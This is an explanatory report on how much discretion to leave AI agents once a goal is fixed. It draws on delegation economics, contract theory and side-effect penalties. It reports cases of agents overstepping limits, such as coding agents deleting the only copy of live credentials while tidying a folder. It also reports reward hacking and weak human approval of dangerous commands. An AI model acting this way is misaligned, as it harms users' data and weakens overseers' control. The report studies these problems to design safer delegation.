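# Which decisions an AI agent may keep when humans fix the goal in advance

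## What is left to decide once the goal is fixed

Delegation means giving someone a task and some freedom over how to do it. Economists and lawyers have long studied delegation between people, such as from a company's owners to its managers or from a client to a broker. People now also delegate to AI systems that trade shares, write code, drive cars and sort files. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a human usually sets the goal, such as a destination for a driverless taxi, and the system forms its own sub-goals and plans for reaching it.

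Humans can fix a goal and still leave most of the decisions to the machine, as two examples show. A pension fund tells a trading program to "sell one million shares by the close", meaning before the exchange's regular session ends that day. An office worker tells an AI assistant to "clean up this folder". The share order gives a number and a deadline, while the folder instruction leaves even the end state rather vague.

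| Open choice | "Sell one million shares by the close" | "Clean up this folder" |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which account's shares, and from which past purchase | Which files count as clutter |
| Timing | All at once, evenly through the day, or mostly in the last hour | Now, or after other programs have finished with the files |
| Method | Which exchange; take the best bid or hold out for a minimum price | Delete, archive, rename, or move to a recycle bin |
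| Money, data and access | What fees to pay and what market data to buy | Whether to read private files, or use administrator rights |
| Helpers | Other brokers or programs | A second AI agent, or a downloaded clean-up tool |
| Stopping or asking | What to do if the price has dropped 8% by noon | What to do with a file it cannot identify |

The vocabulary in this section comes from law and economics. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control. The *principal* is the person or organisation that sets the goal and on whose behalf the agent acts. The *agent* chooses and takes actions towards the goal. An agent can be human, such as a stockbroker, but in this report the word on its own means a machine. The office worker's assistant is a *tool-using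 agent*, a language model that acts by calling programs such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. *Residual discretion* is the set of choices still open to the agent once the principal has stated the goal and the limits.

### Residual discretion as a set of plans

Let G be all the plans that would achieve the goal with the tools the agent has. Let X be the plans that an explicit limit rules out, and I the plans that a clearly implied limit rules out. Residual discretion is what remains:

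D = G \ (X ∪ I)

If the fund adds "at no less than $40 a share", X grows and D shrinks. If only one plan remains, the agent is following an order and has no discretion. If several remain, the request may be underspecified. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines an underspecified request as one whose wording and context do not identify the one sequence of actions that the user intended. This definition assumes that the user has one sequence in mind, but often the user does not. The fund manager may not care which of a thousand selling schedules the agent picks, apart from a few that the manager would object to.

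The members of D are whole plans because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable plan. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) give the example of a firm that lets an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both in the same workflow. They also show that tightening the rules can only shrink the set of permitted actions, but that this guarantee no longer holds if a revision adds new tools. So an agent's discretion can grow while its instruction stays the same. For example, an assistant told to "clean up this folder" has more to decide once it has the password to the office's cloud backup.

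The awkward term in the formula is I, the implied limits, because nobody writes them down. An agent's *scope* consists of the actions, objects and costs that the principal has authorised, explicitly or by clear implication. An action outside it is *overreach*, whether or not the agent completes the task. Courts have had to draw this line for human agents. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a text for law students, sets out the American rule that, beyond express orders, an agent may take acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand them. Someone who has to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's account, but not a games console. OpenAI has since written a definition of scope for its own models. Under any such rule, the agent still has to work out where the boundary lies,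 and if it reads the implied limits too narrowly, it will in practice act with more freedom than D contains.

### Wrong goals, poor execution and harmful means

A principal can lose from delegation because the goal was wrong. Perhaps the fund should have kept the shares. Or the goal the designers wrote down may be a poor substitute for the one they had in mind. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points, and the system circled the scoring targets without ever finishing the race.

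An agent can execute poorly even when the goal and the plan are both sound. For example, it might sell shares in the wrong company because the names are similar, or its script might crash after moving half the files.

Then there are harmful means, where the agent competently carries out a plan that meets the goal and damages something else. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built such a case out of the folder instruction. Their folder holds two junk files, two project documents, and an old backup with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. In the runs they illustrate, three of four commercial and open-source coding agents deleted the credentials as well. The junk was gone, so by the measure of the task they had succeeded. Losing the credentials was a *side effect*, a change in the world that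 the goal did not call for. (Plenty of side effects are harmless. An agent that tidies a folder also updates the folder's "last modified" date.)

One could object that the goal itself was wrong, because the user wanted a tidy folder with the credentials still in it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do classify side effects that way, as a symptom of an incomplete statement of what people value. The two descriptions are compatible, but they point to different repairs. After the accident, the user would still want a tidy folder, but would add a limit on how to get one or have the agent ask first. OpenAI also divides risks differently. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) sorted risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. It has no separate category for harmful means and puts the advice to control side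 effects under execution errors, which is odd because the agents in the folder case executed their plan correctly.

Some experimental evidence supports separating goals from means. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 computer tasks. A *harness* is the software that runs a model's tool calls and determines which of them need approval. Each task had a complete version and others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. With full information, the agents completed 77.0% of runs and respected the constraints in 98.7%. When the goal was missing, completion fell to 13.8%, but compliance was still 92.5%. When the constraints were missing, the agents completed 77.5% of runs but complied in only 4.7%, and no run did both.

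For the 4.7% figure, Huang and colleagues scored the agents against restrictions the agents had never seen, in environments stocked with tools that break those restrictions. A careful human might have missed some of the restrictions too. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents flout rules they know about, and the 98.7% suggests the opposite. The completion rate is more worrying. A principal will usually notice a missing goal because the work does not get done, but an agent that is missing a limit still finishes the task, and a principal who checks only for completion will not notice the problem.

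### Why principals leave choices open

Designers could try to leave an AI agent nothing to decide by specifying everything in advance. Lawyers tried this with contracts long before, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons it fails. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People cannot think of every contingency, at some point identifying more of them and drafting terms for each is not worth the expense, and some conditions are impossible to describe or check. The same is true of the reward functions that designers give to AI systems, where Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They note that a human agent has its own interests, whereas an AI agent in principle has only the goal its designer gave it, so conflict begins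 where the stated goal differs from the intended one.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for agents, recommends stating the end result briefly and giving the agent latitude over the steps, because every extra sentence could introduce an ambiguity. This is sensible advice for a test in a sandbox, but it assumes that the agent will understand what an experienced engineer would, which is in doubt in the folder case. Some detail is still worth including. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for running software systems, recommends naming the exact target as the precaution that takes a user the least effort.

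Even a principal with unlimited patience for drafting has to write the instructions before some of the relevant information exists. The fund manager places the order at nine in the morning, and the program sees the bids at seven minutes past two. Chai and Railton make the point with driverless taxis, which would be useless if riders had to specify every manoeuvre and dangerous if the car had to consult a human before swerving. In economics, the main argument for discretion is that the agent has better information, and formal models weigh this advantage against the risk that the agent will use its freedom badly.

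That leaves approving each step as it comes up, which is slow and less effective than one would hope. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests to take a single action. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the approval rate alone is little evidence of careless review. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, however, the researchers replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify a switch to automated checks, and the testers' own files were not at risk, so people protecting their own files may well be more alert. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if reviewers get tired.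 The agent's users, who approved nearly all single actions, rejected 39% of its plans. People seem to exercise more judgement over a whole plan than over individual steps.

### Features of a task that bear on how much to leave open

Some discretion is unavoidable, but how much is acceptable depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task, including complexity, duration, cost and severity of failure, and several features of the delegation itself. Reversibility, verifiability and granularity matter most for the choices in the table above.

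Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects. Tomašev and colleagues' examples of irreversible tasks include executing a financial trade and deleting a database, so the share order and the folder cleanup are both close to irreversible. Verifiability is how easily the principal can check the outcome. Anyone can confirm by the evening that the program sold a million shares, but it is much harder to tell whether it got a good price, because nobody observes the price that a different schedule would have fetched. The folder looks tidy at once, but people may not notice that credentials are missing until somebody needs them. Granularity is how finely the principal specifies the objective. "Move files ending in .tmp to the recycle bin" is fine-grained, while "Clean up this folder" is coarse, and the agent has to break it into parts itself. Tomašev and colleagues call narrow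 work to a strict specification "atomic execution", and they call it "open-ended delegation" when the agent may divide up the objective and pursue sub-goals.

Their recommendations follow from these features. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In high-stakes domains, it should get access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. A delegator should keep splitting a task until the available checks can verify each piece. Negotiating and checking take effort, so the delegator should skip them when a task is so easy and low-risk that they would take more effort than it is worth.

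Tomašev and colleagues propose this design but do not test it. They also treat reversibility as a property of the task, when it can depend on the method the agent picks, and a principal who rates only the task will miss this. Cleaning up the folder is reversible only if the agent moves files to the recycle bin instead of deleting them for good. In the share order, no one can take back a completed trade, but a program that has sold only a tenth of the shares by eleven o'clock, rather than all of them, can still stop.

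### What people say they want to delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. Each respondent read nine scenarios, drawn from a pool of 45 and covering areas of life from travel to mental health, and said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. They answered "the entire amount" in 15.0% of cases, "none" in 16.0%, and something in between in the remaining 69%. On a scale from 0 to 4, answers averaged 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Trust in the agent strongly predicted wanting more automation. Worry about privacy made no detectable difference once the researchers had accounted for trust and the other factors.

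Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a human keeps the consequential decisions. They propose treating delegation as four separate matters: how much of the task the AI executes, how far the human stays involved, who leads, and who has authority over the final step. These distinctions are useful, but the evidence for the preference is limited. Only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override, and people who wanted no automation were not asked for one. The scenarios were hypothetical, and 88% of the respondents called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. The main question also measured how much of a task people would hand over, but not which choices within it they would keep. One respondent gave a hint about this by asking for an agent that would find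 and coordinate appointment times but get approval before confirming any of them.

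## When limited discretion beats both free choice and fixed orders

Economic theory offers a case for bounded autonomy that does not depend on people's stated preferences. It comes from the delegation problem, which the economist Bengt Holmström posed in 1977. A principal needs a decision that should depend on a fact only the agent can see, but the agent's preferred decision differs slightly from the principal's. The principal cannot use pay to correct this, and can only fix a set of permitted decisions from which the agent picks. Discretion makes use of the agent's information but, as Ball and Gao (2023) note in *Benefiting from Bias*, it also lets the agent move the decision toward its own preference.

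The problem fits AI agents fairly well, because a manager can't motivate a trading program with a bonus. In the share order, the fact might be how fast the market can absorb the shares, which the program can judge from the bids. Suppose its designers rewarded it for finishing early, so it sells somewhat faster than the manager wants. The manager could dictate one pace, allow any pace, or set a maximum and let the program choose a pace within it.

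### A worked example

Let t be the best pace for the principal, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (very slow) and 1 (very fast). If the agent chooses pace y, the principal's loss is (y − t)² and the agent's loss is (y − t − b)², where b is the agent's bias. The agent therefore prefers the pace t + b. Both sides know b, but only the agent sees t.

The best fixed order is 1/2, and its average loss is the variance of t, which is 1/12 or about 0.083. Under free choice the agent picks t + b, so the loss is always b².

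Now suppose the principal sets a ceiling c. The agent picks t + b whenever that is below c, which happens when t is below c − b. Otherwise it picks c. The average loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − t)² dt, with t running from c − b to 1

= b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The slope of this function is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. The loss at that ceiling is b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias b | Loss under a fixed order of 1/2 | Loss under free choice | Best ceiling | Loss under the best ceiling |
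|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, the principal barely needs the ceiling, since it reduces an already small loss by only 13%. With a bias of 0.3, free choice is worse than a fixed order, and the ceiling beats both by a wide margin. With a bias of 0.5, the ceiling is so low that the agent picks it whatever t is, so it is equivalent to a fixed order.

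The ceiling binds when t is above 1 − 2b, and the values of t in that range average 1 − b. So the best ceiling is the pace the principal would choose knowing only that t was in that range. Ball and Gao show that the same condition determines the ceiling under much more general assumptions, and that a more biased agent should get a lower ceiling.

A principal who doesn't know b can still get half the benefit of the best ceiling by forbidding any pace above 1. No value of t calls for such a pace, but under free choice the agent will sometimes pick one. Forbidding it reduces the loss to b² − 2b³/3, or 0.072 when b is 0.3. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) uses a similar argument to show that completely free choice is never the best arrangement in its model. A principal should therefore at least forbid actions that would be wrong under any circumstances.

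### Limits of other shapes

Alonso and Matouschek credit Holmström with proving that a best permitted set exists. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) later solved the case where t is uniform. Alonso and Matouschek found that, for small biases, a ceiling is best for almost all common distributions of t, which may explain why so many firms let division managers approve investments up to a certain size. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) then gave general conditions under which the best permitted set is an unbroken range, and showed that these conditions hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

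The exception is when the agent is strongly biased and low values of t are much more common than high ones. A fixed order is then better, because the agent would overshoot in the many ordinary cases and the principal would gain from its information only in a few rare ones. If t follows an exponential distribution cut off at 1, a fixed order is better once b exceeds the distribution's scale parameter. So if the right pace is nearly always slow and the program is strongly biased toward speed, the manager should dictate a slow pace.

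The best limits can also rule out middle options. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) studied cases where the facts can take only a few values. In these cases, the principal often removes the options between two good ones so that the agent cannot choose a compromise that suits its bias. Anesi and Seidmann compare this to a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors who think a defendant may have committed murder, but definitely did not commit manslaughter, are not allowed to convict of manslaughter as a compromise.

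Ball and Gao find a similar hole in the permitted options, for a different reason. Their agent does not know t at first and must spend effort to learn it. If the agent's bias is small, the principal should set a ceiling and also remove the options around the one the agent would pick in ignorance. That makes staying ignorant worse for the agent, so it investigates. This result applies to an AI agent only if training has led it to trade effort against results. An assistant that deletes files without opening them may be making that trade.

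Anesi and Seidmann show that a principal can be better off with a less informed agent. Suppose the bias is 0.2 and the agent learns only whether t is above or below 1/2. The principal permits just two paces, 1/4 and 3/4. When t is in the lower half, the agent's ideal pace is 0.45, which is closer to 1/4 than to 3/4, so it picks 1/4, as the principal would want. When t is in the upper half, it picks 3/4. The average loss is 1/48, or 0.021, compared with 0.029 for a fully informed agent under the best ceiling. So limiting what an agent sees can be better than limiting what it does, at least when the principal knows the bias well enough to choose the options.

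### When the principal has the bias wrong

The principal usually doesn't know an AI agent's bias very well, but a moderate mistake does limited damage. Suppose the manager thinks the bias is 0.1 and sets a ceiling of 0.9, but the bias is really 0.3. The loss is 0.063, slightly more than the 0.054 under the right ceiling but still less than under either a fixed order or free choice. If the bias is really 0.5, the loss under the same ceiling is 0.142, and the manager would have done much better to dictate the pace. A ceiling can also be too low. If the bias is only 0.1, a ceiling of 0.7 leads to a loss of 0.015, compared with 0.010 under free choice.

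The manager might also be wrong about the direction of the bias. If the program sells too slowly by 0.3, a ceiling of 0.7 never binds and the loss is 0.090, worse than a fixed order. Adding a floor of 0.3 fixes this. The floor never binds on an agent that is too fast by 0.3, and the ceiling never binds on one that is too slow by 0.3, so the loss is 0.054 either way. A principal who knows roughly how large the bias is, but not its direction, can therefore limit both ends without increasing the loss.

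A hard range also helps when the bias is erratic, as it may well be in a language model that usually behaves sensibly but occasionally behaves strangely. If the program must choose a pace between 0.3 and 0.7, its choice can never be more than 0.7 away from the right one, so the loss in a single case cannot exceed 0.49.

### One kind of problem or any problem

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that the classic models' assumption of a known bias is unrealistic for AI systems. (Some economists have dropped the assumption too, as the title *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* suggests.) In their framework, the principal is uncertain about how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and which actions are available to it (its reach). The principal either hands over a decision or keeps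 it, without setting a ceiling.

Suppose first that the principal has to be willing to hand over any decision at all. If the agent shares the principal's values, a theorem by Dorst and colleagues, which Herrmann and colleagues build on, says that this makes sense only under "total trust". For every quantity X and every threshold s,

E[ X | the agent expects X to be at least s ] ≥ s

where E is the principal's own expectation. For example, on learning that the program expects the sale to raise at least $40 million, the manager must come to expect at least $40 million too, and the same must hold for every other quantity and threshold.

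If the values may differ as well, the condition becomes stricter. The agent must strictly prefer one act to another whenever the principal would do so after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. To prove this, Herrmann and colleagues take any pair of acts on which the two would disagree and build a decision problem in which only that disagreement matters. A single disagreement is therefore enough to make delegation a mistake in at least one decision problem.

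The proof assumes that the agent has a very wide range of possible acts. In particular, for any two acts, there must be another that matches the first in some circumstances and the second in the rest. No actual job gives an agent that many options. The theorem is a good reason not to put an agent in charge of everything, but it does not show that an agent needs near-perfect values for a narrow task such as sorting invoices.

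For a single kind of problem, the question is whether the agent's better information is worth more than its different values cost. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own she opens it, and gets 2 on average. Bob has learned one value that the box does not hold. If he had the same values as Alice, she would get 2.33 on average by letting him decide, because he would leave some of the bad boxes shut. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than it is worth to Alice, with equal probability, and this brings her average down to 1.92. Alice should keep the decision, though only just. (Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also penalises missed gains, and come to the same verdict.)

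Wider reach can instead make delegation worthwhile. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but Alice can open three boxes and Bob can open five, and the two extra boxes hold only gains. Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob 1.90. Alice would still hire Bob if he charged a fee smaller than the difference. This result depends on what the extra boxes hold, and Herrmann and colleagues note that wider reach can also make things much worse. The password to the office's cloud backup extends the folder assistant's reach, but mostly by giving it more ways to do damage.

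The principal is assumed to have at least some idea in advance of which problems the agent's powers will cause. The ceiling in the worked example works only if the agent cannot raise it. Neither assumption holds if the agent can give itself new permissions.

### Who decides what the instructions leave out

In the worked example, the loss under the best ceiling is at most b² for every value of t, because the principal cares only about pace. Contract theory starts from the fact that real instructions omit things that matter, and the loss from those omissions has no such bound.

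Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their example, a publisher hires a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, and the book sells well enough that the publisher wants another print run. If the contract does not mention a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether it takes place.

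Who holds these residual control rights matters because people act differently when they expect someone else to have the last word. If the publisher bought the printing firm, the firm's manager would lose the power to refuse a new run, and with it some of the reward for having built a good business. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* compares residual control rights to any other good, which is sometimes best held by one owner and sometimes best split among several. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise the rule as giving the rights to the party whose decisions not written into the contract have the bigger effect on joint profit.

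An agent can have residual discretion without holding any residual control rights. The office worker owns the folder and so holds the residual rights over it. But unless the assistant stops to ask, it will settle whatever the instruction leaves open, because it is the one running the commands. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The users who approved 97% of their coding agent's requests kept all of the formal authority but probably little of the real authority.

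Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what would happen if people treated an AI agent like an owner. Economists sometimes recommend selling a firm to its manager, who then bears all the consequences of running it well or badly. The equivalent for a machine would be to give it all the human values relevant to its work. For example, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designers of a photo-tagging system might reward it for the size of the social network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity, as well as for correct tags. This might discourage offensive tags that lose customers, but it would also give the system several more imperfect measures to exploit.

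They also suggest where a bias like b might come from. If an employer pays for the part of a job that is easy to measure, the worker neglects the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time on creative problem-solving. Designers of a driverless car can easily reward it for arriving quickly, but not so easily for accommodating other drivers. In such cases, the economists advise rewarding the measurable part less strongly than one could. For the share program, that would mean a smaller reward for finishing early.

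Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main point is that human contracts work because law and custom supply much of what the contracts leave out. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, paid per box, and a vase later appears in the way. The worker walks around it, though the contract does not mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. The worker knows that courts and custom will treat the agreement as covering breakage, and that breaking the vase could bring a bill, a bad reputation or embarrassment. Law and custom also protect the worker, who can assume that nobody will hold them to the job if the employer locks the door. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that designers could write these norms into a machine, because a broken vase matters very little if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies and a great deal if the vase is sacred. They conclude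 that an AI agent would need to be able to consult outside norms as people do.

They wrote this in 2018 about robots and reward functions. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect of each other, and most of them could probably explain why one should walk around the vase. This training supplies knowledge of the norms but no sanctions for breaking them, because no one can sue or embarrass a model. The deleted credentials in the folder test also suggest that a model that can explain a norm may still fail to apply it during a task.

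### When to take control back

In the delegation problem, the principal sets the limits once and keeps to them, which is hard to do. A manager who knows that the program's bias is 0.1, and sees it choose a pace of 0.5, can work out that the right pace is 0.4 and will want to correct it. An agent that expects the correction has a reason to exaggerate, and the manager then learns less from its choices. Alonso and Matouschek show that a principal who cannot credibly resist overruling the agent does best by offering it only a few options. An AI agent might similarly learn to inflate its proposals if reviewers routinely scaled them back during training. Limits built into the harness are easier to keep to than limits a manager only promises to respect.

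A better reason to step in is that the agent has begun to make mistakes. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model a project that can run in two ways. Either a human directs the work with AI help and chooses how carefully to check it, or the AI runs alone with a small automatic safeguard. Incidents include false claims about the project and invalid actions, and each incident makes more of them likely for a while. In their simulation,

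rate of new incidents = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × (fading effects of past incidents)

The supervisor wants a good project but has to pay for human time, checking, instability and each handover.

Yan and colleagues first checked whether incidents cluster in real records. In 78 held-out coding sessions with 52 incidents, a model with a memory of past incidents predicted the timing of new ones better than one without it. The same was true in a second dataset of 9,017 decisions by agents under competing objectives. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and the incident labels in the coding sessions are provisional. The results don't show that one mistake causes the next, since a hard stretch of work could produce both.

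They then trained a switching policy in simulation, where higher scores are better and the units have no meaning outside the model. When the AI started in control, the policy scored −93.6, against −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the human started, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for leaving the human in control. Constant human control produced the best final quality and the least instability but took the most human time, so the policy scored better by saving some of that time. A version without the detailed memory of when incidents happened scored −97.2 from a human start, which is worse than leaving the human in control.

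The policy also gave humans more control as risk rose, as one would hope. When the AI started in control, the human's share of the time was 0.9% with incidents half as contagious as in the base case, 46.4% in the base case, and 73.6% with incidents one and a half times as contagious. But the cost of human time mattered just as much. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times the base level cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%, increased incidents, and lowered final quality. An organisation that followed such a policy would supervise an equally error-prone agent far less just because its supervisors were expensive. That is optimal in the model, which leaves out any harm to people outside the project.

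These figures come from a simulated project in which Yan and colleagues assume that checking works and that the supervisor notices incidents promptly. They also hold the distribution of severity fixed, so a run of mistakes makes further mistakes more frequent but not more severe. The supervisor controls only how likely a switch is at each moment. They say that a critical incident may need an immediate override, which the model does not cover, and they regard permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence. The folder case shows why these are needed, since one command deletes the only copy of the credentials and a supervisor who waits for a cluster of incidents will step in too late.

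## What happens to things the goal does not mention

A person who asks for one thing nearly always cares about other things too. For example, the designers of a video site may tell a ranking system to maximise advertising revenue, although they also want viewers to see varied material and to get along with each other. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps optimising for a goal with such omissions will eventually leave the principal worse off than before it started, and that there is no limit to how much worse.

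### The omitted-attributes theorem

In their model, the state of the world s consists of L attributes, and the principal's utility U(s) rises with every one of them. On the video site, the attributes might be revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so all of them draw on some shared resource, such as viewers' attention. The principal mentions only some of the attributes, so the agent's goal rises with those and does not depend on the rest. The agent then changes the world step by step until it can raise the stated goal no further.

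If an unmentioned attribute is above its lowest possible value, the agent can lower it a little, spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute and score higher. The agent therefore stops only when every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. It lowers these attributes only to use the resources they hold.

This can be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. For a guaranteed loss, the theorem needs two conditions:

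- For every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

If compactness holds, complete optimisation takes the principal's utility to u or below, however low u is. This is true whatever method the agent uses and whichever attributes the goal mentions, as long as it omits at least one. If compactness fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete goal that an agent could pursue forever while the principal's utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

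Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is roughly how much utility the principal gains per unit of the shared resource spent on i. With some technical assumptions, compactness holds if the sensitivity of each attribute falls towards zero as the principal gets more of it.

For example, let speed x and safety y share a budget of 10, and let the true value be ln x + ln y, so the sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y. The principal starts at (3, 7) and tells the agent to maximise speed.

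| Speed x | Safety y | True value | Sensitivity of speed | Sensitivity of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 10.00 |

The instruction helps at first, because the principal started with more safety than was worth what the principal gave up for it. A manager who checked at (5, 5) would have concluded that the instruction was good. But by (7, 3) the agent has undone the whole gain, and beyond that the value falls without limit as safety approaches zero.

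If safety could not fall below 4, the agent would stop at (6, 4), which is worth 3.18 and still better than the start. This floor works like the ceiling on pace in the delegation problem. But a principal has to think of safety to set a floor on it, and the theorem is about things the principal did not think to mention.

### When the conditions fail

A fixed goal does this damage only if the agent optimises hard, and many agents don't. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study goals that judge an agent only by outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and a fixed goal becomes catastrophic only when the agent is extremely capable. They also show that limiting capability by the right amount makes the results valuable as well as safe. In the table, that means an agent that can't find improvements beyond (5, 5), though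 it is hard to see how anyone would locate that point in advance. Large models show a similar pattern during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a high score on the stand-in measure goes with real quality early on, but that this link breaks down under further optimisation.

Many instructions also have a natural end. An assistant told to clean up a folder is finished once the folder is clean, whereas one told to maximise speed can always use more resources.

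Things the goal omits may not compete with it. If safety had its own budget, an agent told to maximise speed would have no reason to take from it. In the folder test, deleting the credentials did not help the agents remove the junk, so the theorem doesn't explain the loss. It seems more likely that the agents misjudged what counted as junk. If the user had asked for as much free disk space as possible, the credentials would have competed with the goal, because they take up space too.

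The argument also depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were x + y, every split of the budget would be worth 10.

A related line of work treats the stated goal as the true goal plus an error, and its results imply that an imperfect goal is not always dangerous. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the outcome depends on how heavy each part's tail is, meaning how often it takes extreme values. If the true goal has the heavier tail, very high scores mostly reflect real value and optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that any dependence between the true goal and the error can matter a great deal.

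A goal that mentions every attribute can still be unsafe if it is too simple. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only goals that leave attributes out. In the speed example, getting the diminishing returns right matters more than getting the weights right. An agent that maximises x + 0.9y gives safety nearly full weight, yet it puts the whole budget into speed because each unit of speed always scores slightly more. An agent that maximises ln x + 0.5 ln y gives safety only half its proper weight, but it stops at about (6.7, 3.3), worth 3.10.

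Cross and colleagues ask how accurate an agent's values must be before anyone can rule out the worst outcome. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0 is wrong about only one setting, and it will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrongly valued state can pass an agent like this. The proof gives no reason to think that training is likely to produce one.

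### Penalties for lost options

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to make the agent leave every attribute the goal does not mention unchanged. Any gain in the stated goal is then a gain for the principal. Suppose the principal starts with speed at 3, safety at 4 and three units unspent. The agent can raise speed to 6 while safety stays at 4, which raises the value from 2.48 to 3.18. If the principal starts with speed at 3 and safety at 7, the budget is already spent, so the agent cannot raise speed.

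The difficulty is that the agent has to hold constant a list of things that nobody has written down. Researchers have therefore looked for a penalty on disruption in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × d from the agent's reward at every step, where β is a weight and

d = (1/N) Σ max( R(baseline, z) − R(current, z), 0 )

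The sum runs over all N possible states z. R(current, z) measures how easily the agent can get from the current state to z, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The baseline is a comparison state, such as the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across the N states.

A folder contains a junk file and a credentials file. Each file can be in the folder, in the recycle bin or permanently deleted, so there are nine possible states. If we ignore the time it takes to restore a file, moving the junk file to the bin gives d = 0 because all nine states remain reachable. Deleting it permanently leaves three reachable, so d = 6/9, or about 0.67. With any positive β, an agent that gets the same reward either way will use the bin.

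A weakness of the formula is that it counts every state equally. In the same example, permanently deleting the credentials therefore carries a penalty of 0.67, the same as deleting the junk. If the junk is already gone, deleting the credentials leaves the agent with one reachable state instead of three, and the penalty is only 0.22.

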